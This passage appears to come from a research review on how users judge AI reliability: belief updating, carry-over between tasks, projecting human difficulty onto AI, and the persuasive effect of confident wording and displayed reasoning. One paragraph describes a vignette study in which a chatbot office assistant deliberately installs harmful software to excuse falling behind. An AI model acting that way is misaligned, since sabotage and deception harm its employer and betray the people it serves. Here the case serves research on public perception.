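The assistant's actual accuracy gives a cleaner test, because the random order of the tasks determined the accuracy a participant had just seen. For every 10 points higher the assistant's accuracy was on one task, participants' starting belief about the next was 0.9 points higher. Participants coming from the image questions would therefore start about 5 points higher than those coming from the grammar questions, which is a small effect for a 60-point difference in accuracy. The effect may also partly reflect something else about the grammar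 questions, where the assistant did worse than chance at judging whether a sentence was correct.

### Slow updating

The researchers also asked whether people learned from the assistant's answers as fast as they should have. They used Bayes' rule, which gives the change in belief that new evidence justifies. For this purpose, a starting belief counts as a number of imagined past answers. A belief of 80% could be worth 8 successes and 2 failures, or 80 successes and 20 failures, which would make it much harder to shift. If a belief is worth s successes and f failures, and the assistant then gets c answers right and w wrong, the new belief should be

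(s + c) / (s + f + c + w)

Suppose a user's belief about an assistant has the same weight as having seen it succeed 8 times and fail twice. If the assistant then gets 5 answers right and 5 wrong, the user's estimate of its success rate should fall from 80% (8/10) to 65% (13/20). A user who lowers the estimate only half as far ends at 72.5%.

To find out how firmly people held their starting beliefs, the researchers asked what they would believe if the assistant's next answer were right and if it were wrong. In the example, the replies should be 9/11, or 82%, and 8/11, or 73%. The gap between the replies is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of imagined answers, so a gap of 9 points means that n is about 10. The researchers could therefore use each person's replies to calculate how far that person's belief should move. On average, participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only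 about half as far as they should have. The estimates ranged from 47% to 52%, depending on how the researchers treated people whose replies were inconsistent.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that participants left their rating unchanged after 67% of answers. When they did change it, they moved it about 95% as far as Bayes' rule required, so the average does not mean that they took a half-sized step each time. Some unchanged ratings may hide changes in belief too small to report. Participants were more likely to change their rating when the assistant's answer surprised them.

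Some people never changed their rating within a task on any of the 30 questions. Their beliefs were off by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task. Everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

Even perfect updating would leave large errors after so few answers. If the user in the example sees the assistant get 3 answers out of 10 right, the user's belief should fall to 11/20, or 55%. If it moves only half as far as it should, it falls to 67.5%. If the assistant's true accuracy is 30%, that belief is 37.5 points too high. Only 12.5 of those points come from slow updating, and the other 25 come from the firm but wrong belief the user started with. Users' expectations before they try a task can therefore matter more than how well they learn from it.

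### First impressions and lasting damage

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the answers does not affect the final belief, so five errors followed by five successes should leave a user with the same belief as the reverse. Each early answer should still change the belief more than a later one, because the user has less evidence at that point. If a user's starting belief has as much weight as 10 answers, the first real answer should move it 1/11 of the way towards 0% (for an error) or 100% (for a success), and the tenth should move it only 1/20 of the way.

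In the reanalysis, participants changed their ratings after about 37% of the first three answers in a task and after 29% to 33% of later ones. This is roughly what one would expect if people report only changes that seem large enough to matter, so early changes alone are weak evidence that first impressions have too much influence.

A betting experiment provides better evidence that early errors do lasting damage to trust. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, showed participants 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a stated confidence level. Participants judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong despite high stated confidence. The AI then went back to normal, but over the last 20 questions this group bet an average of 5.3 cents,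 compared with 6.8 cents for people who had not seen those errors. Some caution was reasonable after five confident mistakes, but the group earned less money as a result.

Another version of the game mixed trivia and mathematics questions, with the confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents in the other, so more than half of the drop carried over, even though each question was labeled with its subject. The researchers compared each person's bets before and after the errors, so lasting differences between people cannot explain the result.

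### Expecting AI's abilities to rise and fall together

People may carry impressions from one task to the next because they think of AI as having one general ability. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues examined this idea in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), using 203 American online workers in January 2023. Participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person, and they could earn a bonus if their estimate of the other score was accurate.

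A third of the participants never learned the true scores. On average, they rated AI 3.0 points (out of 12) above themselves and other people only 0.8 points above. The rest saw the true scores after every set. Their estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated the stronger AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

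Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method for scoring school tests. It assumes that a test result depends on the difference between a person's ability, a, and the difficulty of the questions, d:

θ = a − d

A higher θ means a higher expected score. Researchers normally work out a and d from real scores, but here they used participants' estimates, which gave the ability that people *believed* the AI had. One version of the model assumed a single ability for all four subjects, and another allowed a separate ability for each. The researchers then tested how well each version predicted each participant's last four estimates. For AI, the version with separate abilities gave the actual estimates about 10% more probability, so people noticed that AI was better at some subjects than others.

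Participants expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than another person's. Those who saw a weak AI's scores in the first round lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four subjects. This made their estimates for mathematics and video games less accurate, because those had already been too low. Even in the last round, the estimates stayed close to the AI's overall average and differed less between subjects than the true scores did.

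The researchers chose language models for each subject to match the scores of real people, so the true scores were about as closely related across subjects for AI as for people. The experiment therefore shows that people interpret similar scores differently when they come from an AI, but it cannot show how closely the abilities of any real model are related.

### One answer compared with many

These findings seem to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which most single answers did not change anyone's belief about another randomly chosen question. But the experiments differed in what people saw and what the researchers asked.

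| | What people saw | How the tasks varied | What people estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | One answer from an unnamed model | Pairs of questions from 79 tasks | The chance of a right answer to one other question, before and after |
| Biswas and colleagues | Ten answers per task from one assistant | Grammar, travel and images | The chance of a right answer at the start of the next task |
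| Kelly and colleagues | Scores on up to 16 sets of 12 questions | Four trivia subjects | The score on the set they had just done |

The survey measured how much each person's belief changed, which removes lasting differences in how highly people think of AI. The headline figure of 3 to 4 points includes those differences, so the effect of the assistant's actual accuracy is a fairer comparison. One extra right answer out of ten raised the starting belief in the next task by only 0.9 points. Someone whose belief changes by less than a point will probably report no change. In the experiment with the assistant, people usually reported no change even within a single task, though changes too small to report after one answer can still add up over ten.

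The assistant's tasks had little in common, like many of the survey's pairs of questions. But participants knew the same assistant was helping with all the tasks, which gave them a reason to form an opinion of the assistant itself.

### When carry-over is reasonable

Biswas and colleagues treat it as rational for users to reset their beliefs about a system completely between tasks. This is right only if performance on one task doesn't predict performance on another. But newer models often beat older ones at many tasks at once, so a user who doesn't know how good a system is can learn something about it from any task. Vafa and colleagues point out that generalising from one question to another can follow Bayes' rule if a person has beliefs about how the two are related.

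How much should carry over depends on how closely the abilities are related. Suppose that, across all the systems a user might meet, accuracy on tasks A and B varies by the same amount and has a correlation of r. The best straight-line prediction is then

expected accuracy on B = average on B + r × (accuracy on A − average on A)

If the correlation between performance on task A and task B is between 0.3 and 0.4, a system that is 10 points better at A should be, on average, 3 to 4 points better at B. Biswas and colleagues found carry-over of this size, so the size of the effect does not prove that people made a mistake.

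The formula's prediction starts from the average for task B, so users who don't know that average can go badly wrong. Suppose systems average 80% on image questions and 40% on grammar questions, and r is 0.4. For a system that gets 90% of the image questions right, the formula predicts 44% on grammar. A user who knows only that the system did very well on images may expect far more.

Participants in the experiment lacked this kind of knowledge. When the researchers accounted for people's previous beliefs and some personal traits, starting beliefs for the three tasks differed by less than 3 points, while the assistant's accuracy differed by up to 60 points. Participants could hardly have guessed these accuracies, since the researchers had chosen them. Still, not knowing how accurate the assistant was on each task led to much larger errors than carrying over an impression did.

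The design also made carry-over misleading. The assistant's accuracy was 30% on one task, 60% on another and 90% on the third, so it averaged 45% on the task after the 90% one and 75% on the task after the 30% one. Participants had no way to know that a good result on one task was a sign of worse results on the next.

When users cannot check an AI's answers, relying on their impression of it from another task may also be the best they can do. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, describe an experiment by Pareek and colleagues in which people judged an AI on familiar material and used that judgment to decide how far to trust it on unfamiliar material. This works well only if the AI's accuracy is similar on both.

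*Mind the Gap!* also reports an experiment in which 32 bilingual writers used an AI assistant to write charity advertisements in English and Spanish. The assistant was weaker in Spanish, and writers who started in Spanish later used it less in English than those who started in English. Only 16 people worked in each order, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, people who first try AI in a language it handles poorly may miss out on its help in a language it handles well.

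Changes in use do not always come from changes in belief. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people who had used AI on earlier tasks were more likely than a control group to use it on later ones, whether the earlier tasks were easy or hard. Their opinion of the AI may have improved, or they may have just formed a habit of using it.

### From one AI system to others

An impression can also spread from one AI system to another. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues on mistakes in government welfare programmes. People who read about an AI's mistake thought worse of other AI systems doing similar work, while those who read about a human official's mistake generalised less to other officials.

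Manoli and colleagues ran two experiments on moral judgements. In the first, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version of the story, the assistant deliberately installed harmful software on company equipment as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it followed normal procedure. The sabotage made readers think worse of assistants of the same kind in general, whether chatbot or human.

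In the second experiment, the researchers gave the assistant a name and asked 684 people about AIs or humans in general. The AI's sabotage still damaged opinions of all AIs, but the human's sabotage did not damage opinions of all humans. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are. Both experiments used an invented story about deliberate harm, so they are only indirect evidence of how people react when a real chatbot gets a sum wrong.

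A real conversation had more limited effects in an experiment from April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025), some of the 220 participants chatted briefly with a system based on GPT-3.5. Afterwards they feared the chatbot less, enjoyed it more and had a more critical and realistic view of its abilities, but their feelings about AI in general hardly changed. They became less afraid of AI in medicine but not of its more abstract or speculative uses, and they were no more hopeful about what it could do for society.

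Schmidt and colleagues mostly measured feelings, and a sample of 220 could miss small effects. A short, pleasant chat is also much weaker evidence about other AI systems than an act of sabotage would be. A user can learn something about chatbots from it, but very little about whether a government should use AI to make decisions.

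## Judging AI by what people find hard

People also judge an AI's success or failure by how hard the task looks to them. Getting 7 × 8 wrong is stronger evidence that a colleague is bad at mathematics than failing to solve a differential equation. In human projection, people apply the same reasoning to AI. *Human Learning about AI*, by Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux of Harvard University, sets out a theory of how this affects beliefs and tests it with mathematics problems and a parenting chatbot.

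The theory assumes that people sum up an agent, whether a person or an AI, with a single number for ability. They expect more able agents to do better on every task, and all agents to do worse on harder tasks. They therefore treat failing an easy task as stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and passing a hard task as stronger evidence of high ability than passing an easy one.

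Take an invented agent that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong agents pass 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while weak agents pass 70% and 10%. If the agent fails an easy task, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is strong as

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30) = 6%

If it fails a hard task instead, the chance is

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.90) = 31%

The table shows all four possible results and what each one implies about the next hard task.

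| Result seen | Chance that the agent is strong | Expected success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 35% |
| Failed an easy task | 6% | 13% |
| Failed a hard task | 31% | 25% |
| Passed an easy task | 58% | 39% |
| Passed a hard task | 86% | 53% |

These conclusions are right for agents that find the same things hard as people do. But suppose a strong AI passes 90% of tasks and a weak one 60%, regardless of how hard the tasks are for people. Any failure should lower the chance that the AI is strong from 50% to 20%. Someone who still reasons with the human rates will get 6% or 31%, depending on which task the AI failed.

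People may project only partly. The theory expresses this as

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (true difficulty for AI)

where λ is 0 for someone who doesn't project at all and 1 for someone who projects fully. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this formula from a user who starts by guessing that AI finds the same things hard as people do, then adjusts the guess using a vague impression of the AI. The vaguer the impression, the larger λ is, so people who know little about an AI should project more.

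### Predictions about school mathematics

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults in an online sample who got it wrong. These adults solved about 95% of the easiest tenth of the problems and 21% of the hardest tenth. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of all the problems in August 2023 and did about equally well on easy and hard ones.

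The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Participants first tried ten problems themselves, so they had a sense of how hard each one was. On average they gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of success, very close to the true figure. But their predictions fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, while ChatGPT's actual success rate hardly changed.

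People's predictions of how well ChatGPT would do were of little use for deciding which problems to give it. When people predicted another person's results, a prediction 10 points higher went with a success rate 5.8 points higher. When they predicted ChatGPT's results, the success rate was only 0.6 points higher.

Difficulty affected predictions for ChatGPT about half as much as predictions for people. Participants may have only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or they may have thought it was very good at mathematics, since a very able agent should do well even on hard problems. Among people predicting human results, the most optimistic tenth lowered their predictions for hard problems about as little as the ChatGPT group did.

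The experiment also tested how beliefs change. In the ChatGPT group, 809 people gave a prediction for a hard problem, saw whether ChatGPT had solved a different problem, and predicted again. As the theory implies, their beliefs rose more after a success on a hard problem and fell more after a failure on an easy one. Difficulty made more of a difference after a success. By the study's estimates, a success on one of the hardest problems raised beliefs about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest, while a failure on one of the easiest lowered beliefs only about 5 points more than a failure on one of the hardest.

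The researchers suggest that people may also generalise directly between problems of similar difficulty. Participants always predicted the result of a hard problem, so a failure on an easy one may have seemed less relevant. In this experiment, success on a hard problem changed beliefs more than failure on an easy one did.

### Using AI for everything or for nothing

People who judge an AI as having one overall level of ability may struggle to decide which tasks to give it. In a further experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants could assign mathematics problems to an AI or to people. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. With ten problems from each set, the best choice was to give the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI, for an expected 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 correct answers. Giving everything to the AI would yield 13.2, and giving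 everything to people would yield 10.1.

A user who projects fully and tries the AI on the hard set sees it solve 66% of problems that most people fail. A person who did that well would be excellent at the easy set too, so the user gives the AI those problems as well. The AI does worse than people on the easy set, but because the user believes in a single ability, they have to weigh all the results together. In the simplest version of the theory, only the total counts, and the AI's total of 132 (66 + 66) is still higher than the human total of 101 (78 + 23). The user therefore keeps giving the AI both sets.

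The same reasoning can lead a user to reject a useful AI. An AI that solved 50% of the easy set and 40% of the hard set would total 90, so the user would stop using it even for hard problems, where it beats people by 17 percentage points. People who never use the AI also see no results that could change their minds. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that for someone who projects fully, using AI for only one of the two kinds of task is never stable, even when it is the best choice. As AI improves, such a person adopts it too late and then uses it for too much.

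The experiment tested whether a less human-like AI would reduce this. For one group, the AI was named Morgan and had a human-like logo, and its sample answers appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other group, the researchers called it a "black box" and removed all human references. Everyone made 60 choices between the AI and a person, and saw after each one whether their pick had solved the problem. They then made a final choice for ten problems of each kind, with more money at stake.

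In the final choice, 34% of the 59 people who saw Morgan gave the AI both sets, compared with 15% of the 58 who saw the black box. Only 55% of those who saw Morgan made the best choice, compared with 73% of those who saw the black box. In an earlier sample of 309 people, those who saw the black box also gave the AI both sets less often, but they did not make the best choice more often. Many people in that sample had misjudged which set was harder for people, so the researchers labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the later sample.

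Projection may not explain the whole difference, because the black box also lowered people's general opinion of the AI. Before the 60 choices, participants expected Morgan to solve 89% of the easy problems and the black box to solve 75%. The gap in final choices remained when the researchers adjusted for these starting opinions. By the end, however, people who saw Morgan estimated its success at 71% on easy problems and 70% on hard ones, so on average they had stopped expecting it to do worse on hard problems. They estimated people's success on the easy set at 72%, so some may have given Morgan both sets because they thought it would do about as well as people on the easy one. That mistake lost them only 1.2 correct answers out of 14.4.

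The link between participants' beliefs about the easy and hard sets is better evidence for projection. In the larger sample, people who ended with a higher opinion of Morgan on easy problems also tended to think more highly of it on hard ones. For the black box, this link was so weak that it could be due to chance. Presenting an AI as less human may therefore help people judge it task by task, though it may also put them off using it.

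### Strange answers to parents' questions

People can also project onto AI their sense of which mistakes are reasonable. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a prepared one and gives an answer that staff have already checked. The answers are sound, but Dewey sometimes picks the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, neither an answer about where to install the seat nor one about the best brand of baby food helps. But a person might well misunderstand the question and give the installation answer, while the baby food answer is bizarre.

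The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges like these. In each pair, users had asked for the same thing, and parents rated the two answers equally useless but rated one as a much more reasonable misunderstanding. The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. For 451 of the parents, the useless answers they saw were reasonable misunderstandings, while the other 454 saw strange ones.

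Strange errors lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable errors did. At the end, participants could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable errors, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot, or only about 15 and 6 people.

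The result is valuable because it includes parents' use of a real product, but it is less clear that their reaction was wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange error is no worse a sign than a reasonable one, because Dewey's software judges similarity differently from people. But a parent who didn't know how Dewey worked could sensibly worry that a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food understands very little. The study did not test whether strange errors predict further errors, and the answer could differ for a chatbot that writes its own replies.

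### Errors on easy and hard diagrams

A later experiment found much less evidence of projection. Anthis and colleagues asked 577 participants to bid for a diagram-drawing tool, and participants bid less after seeing more failures. The tool failed on the simplest diagrams for half of the participants and on the most complex ones for the other half. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more, but the average bids were $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

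The experiment could have missed a small effect of difficulty. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents in bids, but even two extra failures lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents. If difficulty had an effect of that size, the experiment might not have detected it.

Another reason for the weak result is that both groups saw equally many failures. People who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones, and the theory counts those successes in its favour. In the invented case, suppose the agent tries one easy task and one hard task. If it fails the easy one and passes the hard one, the chance that it is strong is

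(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 29%

If it passes the easy one and fails the hard one, the chance is 38%. The gap between these figures is 9 points, compared with 25 points when people see only a failure. The gap disappears in the Rasch model, the simplest model for scoring school tests, where estimated ability depends only on how many questions someone gets right. Projection can therefore be strong when people see a single screenshot of a failure but barely noticeable when they see a balanced set of results.

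The diagrams also differed less in difficulty than the mathematics problems did. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven with a fork. Most adults could draw either. In the mathematics experiment, fewer than 10% of people failed the easy problems shown to participants, while more than 75% failed the hard ones.

Anthis and colleagues offer a further explanation based on two properties of an AI's profile. Alignment is how well the profile matches what the user expected. Clarity is how sure the user is about where the AI succeeds and fails. Users learn a profile faster when it matches their expectations, but they can also learn an unexpected one if the pattern is obvious. In this experiment, a tool that failed on all the simplest diagrams was odd but easy to understand. Participants also saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, which made the pattern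 even easier to spot.

Participants bid on eight new diagrams of varying complexity, and the average bid might not show whether they had learned the pattern. Someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged. Analyzing bids on the simple and complex diagrams separately would show whether people had changed their view of which diagrams the tool handles well or just of its overall quality.

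The difficulty of the diagrams did affect some beliefs. Before and after the task, participants answered general questions about how useful they find AI, and their answers worsened slightly more after failures on simple diagrams than after failures on complex ones. People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones. This second result came from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs to be replicated. If it holds, people who follow AI more may have learned to expect failures on easy tasks from stories about them.

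To separate alignment from clarity, the researchers propose making some errors hard to predict, for example by having the tool fail at random or whenever a label contains an unusual character. They expect people to mind an unpredictable tool more than one that predictably fails at easy tasks.

### Danger and personal choices

People who evaluate safety systems may also judge an AI by human standards. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) had 33 people rate, from 0 to 100, how well a simulated AI marked everyone visible near railway tracks in 48 short image sequences. Ratings averaged 95 when the AI marked everyone, 66 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 54 when it missed people in plain sight.

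The pattern looks like projection, but danger affected ratings more than visibility did. When the AI missed people who were hard to see, ratings ranged from 36 for people on the tracks close to the train to 82 for people off the tracks and far away. Participants rated the misses this way even though the instructions said that the AI could not assess danger and only had to detect people.

Danger may also explain part of the effect of visibility, because the people in plain sight tended to be closer to the train. When the missed person was on the tracks and close to the train, ratings were lower if the person was hard to see (36) than if the person was in plain sight (45). The scenes differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that people forgive obvious errors. But people may give a low rating because a mistake would be serious, which is a sensible concern for a railway but makes the rating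 a poor guide to how often the AI will miss people.

When there is no right answer, people may expect an AI to choose as they would. In the study by He and colleagues, people tended to predict that GPT-4o's economic choices would be similar to their own. One problem offered a 35% chance of tripling any tokens wagered. On average, participants wagered 32 of their 100 tokens and predicted that the AI would wager 36, but it wagered 12. Someone who wagered 10 tokens more than another participant tended to predict that the AI would wager 3.7 more.

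Participants might simply have remembered their own choices and used them as a starting point. To check this, the researchers also asked them to predict how many of 200 tokens the AI would give to a stranger, a problem they had not answered themselves. People who had been generous in similar problems predicted more generosity from the AI, so they seem to project their general preferences as well as their particular answers.

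In a follow-up, 300 other participants predicted what people would choose. They projected their own choices about as strongly, but their average predictions were much more accurate. Projection works fairly well for predicting people because their choices are, on average, fairly similar to one's own. With AI, it can lead two users to expect opposite choices from a model neither has tried.

### Whether human difficulty predicts AI errors

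Projection does less harm the more closely AI's difficulties match people's. Even in 2023, the match varied between models. On the 414 mathematics problems, the success rate of Google's Bard fell about 3 points for every 10-point rise in difficulty for people. GPT-4 solved nearly all of the problems, so its results varied too little for human difficulty to predict much.

Other studies have found a moderate match between what is hard for people and what is hard for language models. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings for competition mathematics problems and the average accuracy of language models. Models tended to do worse on problems people rated as harder, but the ratings accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how the problems ranked. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between the scores of people and language models on 19 combinations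 of language and text task. For GPT-5, the correlation was 0.47.

What people find hard matches what AI finds hard much more closely in software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time a task takes people accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' success rates. The tasks were similar in kind but varied greatly in length, and some took people more than four hours. Longer tasks also give both people and models more chances to make a mistake.

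For AI agents that operate a computer, how hard a task is for people predicts the agents' failures better than their successes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) grouped tasks by how long they should take a person and by how well five models did on them. Of the tasks that should take a person more than two hours, 76% were also hard for the agents. But of those that should take less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. Someone who judged the agents by what people find hard would usually be right to doubt them on the long tasks but often wrong to trust them on the short ones.

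Visual problems that are easy for people can be extremely hard for AI models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual problems, such as counting the regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which is strong at reasoning and programming, scored 3.5%. All six models now have successors, so these figures may be out of date.

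Models can also succeed where people fail. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people had got wrong in all three recorded human attempts. Models can also miss quiz questions that most people get right. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), 67% of people correctly answered "lantern" to one Japanese question, while GPT-4o often answered "torch".

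*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) helps explain why these results differ so much. It compared how long people took to solve 100 puzzles with how much reasoning text AI models generated for them. Within a single type of puzzle, such as Sudoku or mazes, puzzles that took people longer also took models more reasoning, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles took people the longest but took every model the least reasoning, while mazes took models the most reasoning and people less time than average.

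These figures measure effort only on puzzles that people and models solved, not how often they failed. If errors follow the same pattern, projection is a reasonable guide within one kind of task but a poor one between kinds. A user who sees a model solve a hard arithmetic puzzle could then expect it to solve an easier one, but not necessarily an easy maze.

Even within one kind of task, some measures of human difficulty don't predict how well AI will perform. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a review of software that grades short school answers, found that how often human graders agreed did not predict how well language models graded the same questions. Graders may disagree because a question is vague, while models may struggle with children's spelling. Asking a model which questions people find hard is also unreliable. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models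 tended to agree with one another about difficulty without getting closer to what students found hard.

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection an error in itself. A user who knows little about an AI needs some basis for a first guess, and human difficulty is a familiar one. Learning about each kind of task separately would avoid false conclusions from one kind to another, but it would take many more trials and could delay useful work. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that simple notices about where an AI does well and badly could make users' expectations more accurate.

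## How confident and detailed answers affect belief

Users can also judge an AI by the answer itself. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together may have no easy way to check the reply, but can still notice how confident it sounds and how long and detailed it is. These clues are useful with a human adviser, since many people hesitate or say little when they know little about a subject. A language model can write fluently and at length about almost anything, so its tone, length and detail may be poor guides to whether it is right.

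Models hold some information about their own errors. When a model chooses between possible answers, it gives each one a probability, and these probabilities tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Chatbots don't normally display them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025) measured how much of this information reaches users through the text.

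### Two gaps between models and users

The calibration gap is the difference between how well a model's internal confidence matches its accuracy and how well users' confidence in its answers does. To measure the match, researchers group answers into bands by confidence and find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band. They then average these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Suppose a user gives 30 answers a 90% chance of being right, when 60% of them are, and gives 10 others a 50% chance, when half of them are. The calibration error is

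(30/40) × 0.30 + (10/40) × 0 = 0.225

The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well the user's confidence does. Both are again measured by the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

A model can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, meaning distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 60%. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

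### Longer answers and matched wording

Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answer trivia questions. They picked about 350 questions per model, ranging from low to high internal confidence. GPT-3.5 got 55% of these right, PaLM 2 got 50%, and GPT-4o mini got 63%. They then showed 301 US adults 40 questions each, with the model's answer and usually an explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct.

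The 122 participants who saw ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the exam questions, participants also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The study used a larger share of low-confidence questions than the full exam set contains, which may explain part of this overestimate. It is less likely to explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on whether people's estimates are too high overall. Participants who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better at judging answers about it.

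The other 179 participants saw rewritten explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some were long, some were short, and some gave no reasons. For GPT-3.5, the long ones typically had 115 words and the short ones 34. Participants were more confident in the answers when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer. But the extra detail did not help them judge which answers were right, since the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons.

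To test whether better wording could close the gaps, the researchers kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. This was a simulation, since no participant used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

Matched wording did not improve participants' own answers to the exam questions. Across these experiments, participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps most when people can look up a better one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment with a similar result, in which displaying an AI's confidence scores improved the calibration of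 people's trust but not their decisions.

### Displayed reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and chatbots often show users this text or a summary of it. The text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues tested its effect on 125 high-school graduates, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgement. The table shows the percentage of answers that each group of 25 accepted.

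| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66 | 51 | 15 |
| Full reasoning | 75 | 54 | 21 |
| Argument for the answer | 74 | 58 | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their data, showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so these participants separated the two as well as those who saw arguments on both sides. The two-sided arguments had the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which matters more when errors have serious consequences. Each group made only about 100 judgements of each kind, so a difference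 of 7 points could easily be chance.

Participants' reactions to the reasoning are better evidence of persuasion. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the ones they accepted were wrong. Reasoning they found unhelpful was a useful warning. They accepted only 36% of those answers, and their judgements were correct more often (67%, compared with 56% when they found the reasoning helpful).

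Other research suggests that people's trust in an answer depends on more than its quality. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reviews experiments in which trust depended more on whether people agreed with the model's answer than on how good its reasoning was. Citations can raise trust even when the sources barely support the answer, according to research cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers and did not always trust the better one. Some ignored the explanations because they felt they already knew the topic.

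### "I'm not sure, but"

People rely much less on answers that express doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on how it began. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", and 88% for "I'm sure it's". Such phrases are imprecise, though. "I'm fairly sure it's" means much the same as "I'm pretty sure it's", but its rate was 68%.

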